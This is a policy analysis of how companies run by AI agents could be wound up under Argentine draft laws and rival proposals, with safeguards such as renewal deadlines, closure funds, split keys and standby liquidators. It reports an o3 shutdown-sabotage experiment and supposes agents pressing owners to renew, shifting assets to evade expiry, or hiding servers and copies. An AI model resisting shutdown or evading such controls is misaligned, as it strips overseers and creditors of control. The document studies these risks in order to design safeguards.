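The company would have dissolved in 2028, but under article 159 it would remain a legal entity until the registry cancelled its entry. Outsiders could keep treating it as an ordinary company until someone registered the dissolution.

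Article 161 then puts the administrators in charge of the liquidation by default. In this company the administrator is the agent, which has stopped. The article also gives the owners thirty days to name a liquidator, but it is unclear when this replaces the default. If they do not name one, or if the liquidator does nothing, any owner can ask a judge to appoint one. Article 161 does not give creditors this right, and the only owner here is a company with nobody in it.

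A creditor would have to use bankruptcy instead, which puts a court-appointed trustee in charge. That would work only if somebody was owed enough to bother filing. If the company owed twenty suppliers $50 each, it might well stay on the register until 2037.

The result could be worse if the agent were still running, for instance on a server it had paid for a year in advance. The law would then require it to sell the company's assets, pay the creditors and switch itself off. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs in the first round of tests. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down, with no mention of the model itself. Models that already resisted did so more when told that no other copy existed.

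These tests were artificial, and newer models have since overtaken the one tested, so the 79% is weak evidence of how a present-day agent would behave as a liquidator. It is still a good reason not to make an agent the default liquidator. If a liquidator planned to preserve a copy of the agent as evidence, telling the agent so might also help.

Article 158 puts pressure on humans. Once a company has dissolved, its administrators may only deal with urgent matters and start the liquidation, and they are personally liable for any other business. Owners are also liable if they knew or should have known about the situation and had the power to stop it but did nothing. A human founder who kept the shares and ignored the agent could lose far more than the company's money. The rule would have no effect on an agent and little on an owner that was itself a company with no assets.

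### Ten years to remove an inactive company

The draft does let a registry remove a company on its own initiative, but article 168 sets a very high bar. All of the following must be true:

- The company has filed no accounts with the registry or the tax authority for ten financial years in a row.
- It has registered no corporate act for ten years.
- Its tax number was cancelled more than five years ago.
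- It has no lawsuit or arbitration pending.

The registry then publishes a notice for five days and waits ninety days for objections. Anyone with a legitimate interest can suspend the process by objecting. A British company that stopped filing could cease to exist in a little over five months.

An agent could easily avoid the conditions, because it would only have to leave one unmet, for example by filing one set of accounts every nine years. A pending lawsuit would also protect the company, so a creditor who sued an abandoned company would accidentally keep it on the register.

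Article 168 treats a removed company's assets more carefully than the British procedure does. The registry can appoint someone to liquidate them and pay the company's debts. The remainder goes to the state for public education, though the owners have two years to claim their share. Owners who hold a majority of the capital can have the company reinstated within one year, compared with six years in the UK.

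Argentina's provinces run their own registries, so they would do much of this work. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the Corrientes provincial senate expressed concern that several of the bill's registry articles could intrude on provincial powers. If the provinces and the national government disagreed about who sets the rules, removals could become slower and less consistent.

### Companies that break the law

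Article 17 would be the main way to close an automated company that was solvent but harmful. If a company with a lawful purpose carries on unlawful activities, a court can dissolve and liquidate it, on request or on its own initiative, without a prior criminal conviction. The judge chooses the liquidator, which avoids the problem with article 161. Any surplus goes to the state, and the owners and administrators are personally liable for the company's debts, except owners who can prove good faith.

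This remedy is powerful in some ways. Someone who had lost money to the company could ask for its closure without first winning a debt case, whereas a British public-interest petition has to come from a minister.

Article 17 applies only if the activity is a crime, is continuous and is the company's main business. An agent that ran a real online shop and cheated one customer in fifty would probably fall outside it, as would one that broke consumer rules carrying only civil penalties. Many fraud offences also require intent. If no human knew what the agent was doing, the company's lawyers could argue that nobody had committed a crime. The draft does not deal with this, so a court would have to decide whether an activity can be criminal when no person has committed a crime.

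Where article 17 doesn't apply, article 3 lets a court disregard the company's separate personality if someone uses it to break the law or to frustrate other people's rights. The claimant does not have to prove fraudulent intent. This makes owners or controllers pay in a particular case, but the company can keep operating.

### How an Argentine DAO would end

The draft treats a DAO as a separate type of company from the automated company. A DAO must have at least one human legal representative, and its system must link every share to an identified owner. Its digital records must let someone reconstruct its finances at any time, which would help a liquidator.

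Article 265 adds three grounds for dissolving a DAO:

| Ground | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It becomes technically and permanently impossible to run the main program | Someone has to establish that the failure is permanent |
| The DAO loses access to its program for good, through no fault of its members | The program may keep running, with the money still inside |
| Someone changes the program so that it no longer identifies the members | The dissolution takes effect only when someone registers the change |

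The loss-of-access rule addresses a real problem, since losing a private key can leave a DAO unable to change its own software. But dissolving the company would not recover the key. A liquidator would inherit the same locked program, and strangers might keep using it. The condition about fault is also odd, because the rule would not apply if members had deliberately destroyed the key, even though outsiders would need just as much protection.

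The identification rule depends on members to report their own violations, and those who removed the identity checks in order to hide would have no reason to register the change. Article 261 partly makes up for this by letting the registry cancel the registration of a DAO that fails to keep its members identified, but the registry would first have to discover the failure.

None of the three grounds covers a DAO that loses its human representative. That seems like an oversight, because the representative is the person a court or registry would try to contact.

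### A rival bill with a human on call

Marcela Pagano, a member of the Cámara de Diputados, Argentina's lower house, has proposed a different reform, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. It would also recognise automated companies, but each would need a human compliance officer who lives in Argentina. The officer would answer for the system's lawful operation and for the company's obligations to the tax authority, workers and consumers.

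If the compliance officer's post stays empty for thirty days, the company does not dissolve, but owners and administrators who agreed to or tolerated the vacancy lose their limited liability for debts that arise during it. Suppose the compliance officer resigns on 1 May, the company takes on a debt of 10 million pesos on 10 May, and nobody fills the post until 15 June. The owners could have to pay the May debt themselves, even after the new officer starts. They would have limited liability again for debts that arose from 15 June.

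This is a clever way to make owners care about a vacant post without relying on a registrar to notice it, but it works only if the owners have assets to lose. If the owner is another company run by the same agent, the creditor may only gain a claim against a second company without assets. To address this, Pagano's bill would require companies to identify the humans who hold more than 10% of the capital or votes, or who control the company in some other way, through however many layers of ownership.

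The bill would also require automated companies to keep records that allow someone to reconstruct their important decisions, and would require larger or riskier companies to buy insurance. For DAOs that operate anonymously, it would make the people who in practice governed the program or benefited from it personally liable without limit.

SIMOSO is unusual in dealing directly with insolvency. Its article 49 would apply the ordinary bankruptcy law, with adjustments, to automated companies and DAOs. The bankruptcy case could reach the responsible human and the real owners, and the digital wallets and keys needed for the liquidation would have to be traceable and available. In the explanatory notes, Pagano calls the insolvency of such companies a problem that no country in the region has solved.

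Article 49 addresses the right problem, but it only sets out principles. It doesn't require anyone to keep a spare key or set a penalty if the keys are missing when the company fails. The government would have to propose detailed rules later. As it stands, if an agent held the only key, a trustee would have a stronger legal claim but still couldn't open the wallet.

### The debate, and where the bill stands

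Milei argues that autonomous software needs limited liability. This is a reason to let companies run by such software exist, but little of his argument is about how they should end. Limited liability makes the ending more important, because creditors can be paid only out of the company's assets.

Yuval Noah Harari's objection that an AI manager has no prison to fear applies to some extent to the government's draft. The draft's strictest rules on closure, articles 17 and 158, rely on making administrators and owners personally liable. The threat of liability would deter a human who was paying attention, but not an agent, and it would come too late to influence a human who had no idea what the agent was doing.

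Argentine lawyers raised the related difficulty of how to attribute intention, responsibility and evidence when a business no longer has human operators. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) described this as the most delicate legal point. Article 14 makes the company pay, but it does not help a court decide what the company intended, which article 17 may require it to do.

The bill stalled for a time, but the government's allies revived the committee debate in August despite criticism of Sturzenegger's proposals, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that specialists who spoke to the committee that month disagreed about the bill. The government then decided to amend it, and the main change would concern automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026).

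Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the new version of the bill would require automated companies to have responsible humans. iProfesional reported afterward that Congress was still discussing the bill and could change it further. Under the draft, it would take effect 180 days after publication if passed.

Bullrich's change could matter more for closing companies than for running them. If the responsible human has to be an administrator, article 161 would make a human the default liquidator, and the court and registry would have someone to contact. If the human only has to accept blame, as a kind of compliance officer, the agent could still run the liquidation. Either way, creditors still could not ask for a liquidator under article 161, and the process under article 168 would still take ten years.

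### The A-corp

The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that Arbel and colleagues propose for AI agents starts instead with its human owners. The owners would give the company's digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then pass narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to order supplies but not to borrow money. Every valid act would be traceable to the owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

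Arbel and colleagues expect market competition to close many A-corps. An AI manager that depends on the company's resources has a reason to choose its subordinates carefully and audit them. A-corps that do this badly will waste their resources, lose to competitors, run out of money and "die". Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those whose agents work towards consistent goals.

This is a plausible account of which businesses would survive, but running out of money does not legally end a company. An A-corp that could no longer pay for computing would still own its name, its debts and perhaps a wallet that nobody could open. The paper has sections on how A-corps work, on a registry and on making them compulsory, but none on winding one up. Presumably the ordinary rules would apply, so the human owners could vote to close the company and creditors could take it to court.

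That would be a large improvement on a memberless LLC, because someone would always have had the right to close the company and a liquidator would know whom to question. The owners might still die, lose interest or disappear, and a profitable A-corp could carry on without them for years. To prevent this, a law could make the certificate expire unless an owner renewed it, though the agents might find it easy to renew it on the owner's behalf.

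The certificate also would not stop an agent with the private key from sending the company's bitcoin to someone else after a liquidation began, because a blockchain does not check certificates. The liquidator would have a clear legal right to get the bitcoin back but would have to find the recipient.

Arbel and colleagues think that too few people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, so the law would have to require them. This requirement is probably the part of their plan that matters most for closing companies, because without it a founder who wanted a company that nobody could close would register an ordinary LLC.

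### Kargieman's off-switch

Emiliano Kargieman, the Argentine founder of the satellite company Satellogic, has proposed an automated company with a human committee, insurance and an off-switch. Of the proposals from Argentina, his comes closest to treating the software as something that must be shut down separately from the company. The dissolution rules in the government's draft would change an automated company's legal status but leave its agent running.

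The off-switch, the committee and the insurance would depend on each other. An off-switch is useful only if somebody has the authority and the courage to press it, and a committee could supply both. The committee would need to be independent of the founder, who would often have the most to lose from switching the company off. Insurance would matter most once the switch was pressed, because the company would have no income to compensate customers with unfinished orders.

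## Which extra safeguards would make the ending dependable?

An off-switch like Kargieman's is useful only if somebody will press it, and most ways of ending an AI-run company can fail for similar reasons. Nobody may notice that the company should close, or nobody may be willing to pay for closing it. People in other fields have dealt with versions of these problems. Investment funds have end dates, for example, and coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they dig.

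The table lists six safeguards, each with the closest proposal for AI-run companies. Where a proposal covers only part of a safeguard, the rest is an extrapolation from how other industries use that safeguard.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Closest proposal for AI-run companies |
|---|---|---|
| A life that lapses unless a human renews it | An agent keeps paying the fees of a company nobody wants | Permissions with end dates (Arbel and colleagues) |
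| A closure fund paid in advance | There is no money for a liquidator | Compulsory insurance (Kargieman, Pagano's bill) |
| A closure plan written in advance | The liquidator does not know what the company owns | Records of important decisions (Pagano's bill) |
| A liquidator named at formation | Nobody has the authority to start | – |
| A deposited copy of the private keys | Only the agent can move the cryptocurrency | Keys available in a bankruptcy (Pagano's bill) |
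| A duty to cut off companies that have ended | The agent goes on trading | Businesses must check agents' credentials (Arbel and colleagues) |

### A life that lapses unless a human renews it

According to Schwartz, early US state laws required founders to limit a company's life, often to twenty years or less, and legislatures began to allow perpetual companies only in the late nineteenth century. If founders choose an end date today, managers usually can't change it by themselves, because amending the charter takes a vote of the owners.

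The model contract for private equity funds has a stricter renewal rule. The fund ends after ten years unless a committee of investors agrees to one more year, and a second extra year needs the consent of a majority of the investors. A Delaware LLC could copy this with a rule that it dissolves on 31 December of any year unless a named person has passed an identity check and signed a renewal. The forgotten company with $5,000 set aside for its fees would dissolve within a year, instead of staying on the register for up to thirteen years. In Britain the owners would still have to vote to end the company, so Parliament would have to change the law to make a company end automatically when nobody renews it.

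Deadlines close many companies. Of the 690 SPACs (shell companies that raise money to buy another business by a deadline) that launched in 2021, 40% had liquidated by December 2023, 29% had completed a deal and 17% had announced one. But a SPAC is unusually easy to close, because nearly everything it owns is cash in a trust.

A deadline can also make managers behave worse as it approaches. A SPAC's founders typically get 20% of its shares for almost nothing, and those shares are worthless without a deal, so they have a reason to buy a bad company before time runs out. An agent whose company is about to expire could be in a similar position. Arbel and colleagues suggest that agents which pursue their goals through a company may come to treat its dissolution as the shutdown that matters. Such an agent might press its owner to renew the company, or sell the business cheaply to another company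 with a later end date.

An AI agent could get around its company's expiry date by selling the assets to another company it runs. Private equity managers do something similar openly when they set up "continuation funds" to buy assets from a fund that is about to expire, but their investors can take cash instead of moving to the new fund. If one agent ran both companies, there would be nobody to refuse the sale. A renewal rule would therefore need to forbid sales to related companies in the final months before expiry unless a human approved them.

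Schwartz's main argument for limited life doesn't apply well to AI-run companies. He argues that fund managers work hard because they will need investors for their next fund, and he accepts that this incentive fails for managers who expect no later career. For an AI-run company, renewal would mainly be a way to check that some human still wants it to exist.

An honest owner could miss the renewal because of illness or a lost email. A ninety-day grace period would help. During that time, the company could finish existing orders but take no new ones. A human who renews without looking is harder to deal with. The renewal form could include a field for the name of the person who can switch off the agent, and the law could make the signer liable for a false answer.

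### A closure fund paid in advance

Coal mining has the best-documented closure funds. A 1977 US law requires a company to submit a plan for restoring the land and provide a financial guarantee before it starts to mine. According to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the guarantee is supposed to be large enough for the regulator to finish the restoration if the company doesn't. The company can buy a surety bond, which is another firm's promise to pay, or hand over collateral such as cash. States may also accept a self-bond, which is backed by the mining company's own finances. Regulators held guarantees worth $10.2 billion in 2017.

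Mining companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016, and about three-quarters of these covered the clean-up, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute, which used GAO figures. Creditors of an AI-run company with no assets would be much better off with a fund that reliable.

Mine restoration bonds are often too small. A report to the West Virginia Legislature gives the legal range there as $1,000 to $5,000 an acre. *Repairing the Damage* (2021), a report by the environmental campaign group Appalachian Voices, estimated that restoring 633,000 acres in seven eastern states would cost $7.5 billion to $9.8 billion, or roughly $12,000 to $15,000 an acre. The states held about $3.8 billion in bonds. Some companies will do the work themselves, so taxpayers won't have to cover the whole gap. But regulators generally can't spend one mine's bond on another, so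 the total overstates the protection.

Pooled funds, into which every company pays, have also had trouble. Virginia hasn't adjusted its fee per acre for inflation since setting it in 1991, so the fee has lost about 58% of its value, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines* (2025). In West Virginia, bonds and the state's pooled money totaled $1.1 billion, against estimated costs of $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion (West Virginia University, 2024). ProPublica found that state and federal officials had received repeated warnings about the fund over 40 years.

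Pennsylvania has done better with separate trusts. Pennsylvania DEP's *Bureau of Mining Programs July 23, 2026 Update* (2026) lists 69 fully funded trusts, which held $356.9 million against a target of $276.6 million. Another seven were partly funded and held $56.9 million of the $125 million they needed. The partly funded trusts had about half their target in December 2015 and slightly less than half in 2026, which suggests that funds that start too small rarely catch up.

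A fund also does nothing until somebody declares that the company has failed. *Coal mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages, watchdog says* (Romero) reports that a 2026 GAO audit found that 56% of the 5,247 permitted coal operations in the US had produced no coal since 2000. The federal regulator did not track how long mines took to finish clean-up after they last produced coal, and its staff had fallen from 408 to 265. *Hundreds of mines stopped producing coal decades ago* (Ward) reports that hundreds of these idle mines in Appalachia still needed restoring. Owners who never formally close a mine can put off paying for its clean-up. An AI-run company's fund should therefore open automatically, for instance when a renewal lapses.

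### What a $10,000 fund would change

The example company owes $90,000 and has $40,000 in the bank, plus $25,000 in cryptocurrency that only the agent can move. Suppose its founder had also paid $10,000 into a fund held by an outside firm, and a specialist charges $10,000 to search for the key to the cryptocurrency.

| Use of the fund | Creditors receive per dollar owed |
|---|---|
| No fund, no search | 39 cents |
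| No fund, search succeeds | 54 cents |
| No fund, search fails | 28 cents |
| Fund pays for the search, which succeeds | 65 cents |
| Fund pays for the search, which fails | 39 cents |
| Fund goes to the creditors, no search | 49 cents |

These figures assume the bankruptcy trustee takes the maximum pay on everything except a search that the fund pays for directly. With the fund, a failed search no longer leaves creditors worse off than if there had been no search.

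Who gets any unspent money also matters. If it goes to the creditors, a search makes sense only when it has at least a 39% chance of success. If it goes back to the founder, creditors would want a search even at a 5% chance, when the expected gain is under $1,200. But a refund would give the founder a reason to cooperate. The best rule might be to refund the founder only for handing over a working key and a full list of accounts, which would make the search unnecessary.

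The fund would matter most if the agent had spent everything. Creditors would then get about 9 cents per dollar, and the trustee could earn up to $1,750, instead of the small flat fee for a case with no assets. That might be enough to get somebody to find the server and stop the agent.

A compulsory fund of $10,000 would be about 90 times the cost of forming a Delaware LLC, so it would put off many honest founders. A surety bond for the same amount would tie up less money. At a rate of 3% a year, the founder would pay $300 annually. A surety would also want to know whom it could pursue for repayment and might refuse a company with no human in charge, which would be a useful check. However, GAO reported that regulators sometimes struggled to judge whether sureties were financially sound.

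A company's promise to keep $10,000 in its own wallet would be a self-bond and probably worthless by the time anyone needed it. Three of the largest US coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, and GAO asked Congress to consider abolishing self-bonds. As of February 2026, Congress had not done so.

### A closure plan and a person to carry it out

Besides money, a liquidator needs to know where the company's servers are. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required the largest banks to write "living wills", plans for closing the bank in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans and can restrict a bank whose plan is not credible.

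In April 2016 the two regulators jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest banks. Four had fixed the problems by December, and the regulators barred the fifth, Wells Fargo, from some kinds of expansion until it fixed its plan in 2017. In 2024 they still found weaknesses in four of the eight banks' plans. Having a plan doesn't guarantee a smooth ending. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first one in December 2022 and failed three months later, and the FDIC needed just over two weeks to sell it.

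A small AI-run company would need a much shorter plan than a bank, perhaps a page. It would list the bank and hosting accounts, domain names, wallets and continuing contracts, and explain how to preserve the logs before switching off the agent. Unlike a bank, the agent could update the list every day at almost no cost.

If the agent writes the plan for its own shutdown, it could leave out a server. An outsider should test the plan, for example by using it once a year to pause the agent for an hour. The test would show whether the shutdown mechanism worked, but would not reveal a second copy of the agent elsewhere. Comparing the plan with the company's bank statements would catch some omissions, since the statements might show monthly payments to an unlisted host. Payments in cryptocurrency would be harder to match to a supplier.

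A standby liquidator, whom the founder would name when forming the company, is the obvious person to run that test. A Delaware LLC's agreement can already name who will wind it up, so a founder there could do this today. Someone would then be entitled to take charge when a memberless LLC dissolves. Naming a liquidator would also have prevented the worst result under Argentina's draft, in which the agent becomes its own liquidator by default.

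Standby liquidators are largely untested in ordinary company law. The nearest equivalent is in finance, where investors in bundles of loans often require a back-up servicer, a firm that takes over collecting the payments if the first one fails. Banks and investors pay well to keep such a firm ready, but a small company might not.

Standby liquidators who charge little could easily become liquidators in name only. Someone who charged 4,000 companies $50 a year each would earn $200,000 a year but could not close many of them at once. A law could cap the number of companies each liquidator takes on and let the liquidator draw on the closure fund. It should also require a named successor, because a company that pays its fees on time could outlive its liquidator.

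A dishonest liquidator might try to take over a healthy business. The appointment should therefore take effect only after an event an outsider can check, such as a lapsed renewal or a court order, and the owner should have a short time to object.

### A copy of the keys

A deposited key would be worth up to $23,250 to the example company's creditors, more than twice the closure fund. Pagano's bill comes closest to requiring a deposit. Under the bill, keys must be available in a bankruptcy, but it does not specify who should hold them.

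Anyone who held a complete copy of the key could steal the coins, so it would be safer to split the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979, and its simplest version uses a straight line. The key is the point where the line crosses the vertical axis, and each of three custodians gets one other point on the line. Any two custodians together can draw the line and find the key. One custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

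If each custodian had a 2% chance of a break-in in a given year, a thief would have a 2% chance of stealing a single complete copy, but only about a 0.12% chance of stealing two of the three shares. This assumes the break-ins are independent, which would be wrong if all three custodians used the same software.

Splitting control among several people does not help if they misunderstand what they are approving. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to approve each transfer. The thieves had tampered with the signing software, so the approvers thought they were making an ordinary payment. Custodians can also lose keys. Prime Trust, a Nevada company that held cryptocurrency for others, lost access to some of its wallets and spent about $76 million of customers' money on replacement coins in 2021 and 2022.

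The bigger weakness for an AI-run company is that an agent can create a new wallet in seconds and move the coins there, so the deposited key would open an empty wallet. To prevent this, the custodian would have to co-sign payments. The agent could keep a small wallet for daily spending, say $1,000, and need the custodian's signature to move anything else. In the example company, this would protect $24,000 of the $25,000. Co-signing would slow the business down and cost more than storing a copy of the key, so it makes sense only for companies with substantial cryptocurrency.

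### A duty to cut off companies that have ended

The law can end a company without its bank or web host finding out, as happened with some of the companies that India struck off. A cut-off duty would require banks and cloud providers to check the register regularly and stop serving companies that are no longer on it.

Arbel and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for agents that are still trading. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials against a public registry, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. They expect too few businesses to check voluntarily, partly because some customers and suppliers prefer secrecy and others would rather not know. A hosting company that is paid on time has little reason to ask whether the customer still exists. Penalties under the proposal could include shared liability for businesses that skip the check, and they suggest that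 a lighter version could cover only high-risk fields such as finance.

Checking whether a company is still registered would cost little. Companies House already publishes its register in a form that software can read, so a bank could check its whole customer list against the register every night.

An instant cut-off would make mistaken strike-offs more harmful. If 1% of the UK's roughly 68,000 compulsory strike-offs between April and June 2026 were mistakes, it would have shut down nearly 700 working businesses in three months. Providers should therefore stop outgoing payments first, suspend the software after a few weeks, and keep the data for a year or more. A business that returned to the register would need its data, and a liquidator would need it as evidence.

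An agent could get around the duty by opening a hosting account in another company's name or using a foreign provider. Arbel and colleagues think an agent without a registered company would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers prefer customers they can sue. This is probably true of large providers that bill at the end of the month, but a small host that takes cryptocurrency in advance has much less reason to care whether it can sue.

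### Companies that would avoid the rules

Founders could avoid these safeguards by not declaring that AI agents run their companies. If Delaware required a closure fund only from companies that declared this, few founders would do so. If the rule covered every LLC, at $10,000 each, the 1.65 million on Delaware's register would have to set aside about $16.5 billion in total, more than all the guarantees that US regulators held for coal mines in 2017.

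A better approach might be to let every company either pay into a fund or name a verified human who renews the company each year and personally guarantees the same $10,000 towards closing it. Most small businesses would choose the guarantee and pay nothing unless they were abandoned. A nominal human could still sign, but anyone who guaranteed 4,000 companies would be risking $40 million. A person with no savings would have little to lose, so the registrar would need to limit how many guarantees one person could give.

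On their own, these safeguards wouldn't reach software that never registers a company, because it has no certificate to lapse and no founder who has to pay into a fund. The cut-off duty could still affect it if the law also required providers to refuse customers who can't show who they are. Banks already do this in most countries, so the main change would be for cloud providers.
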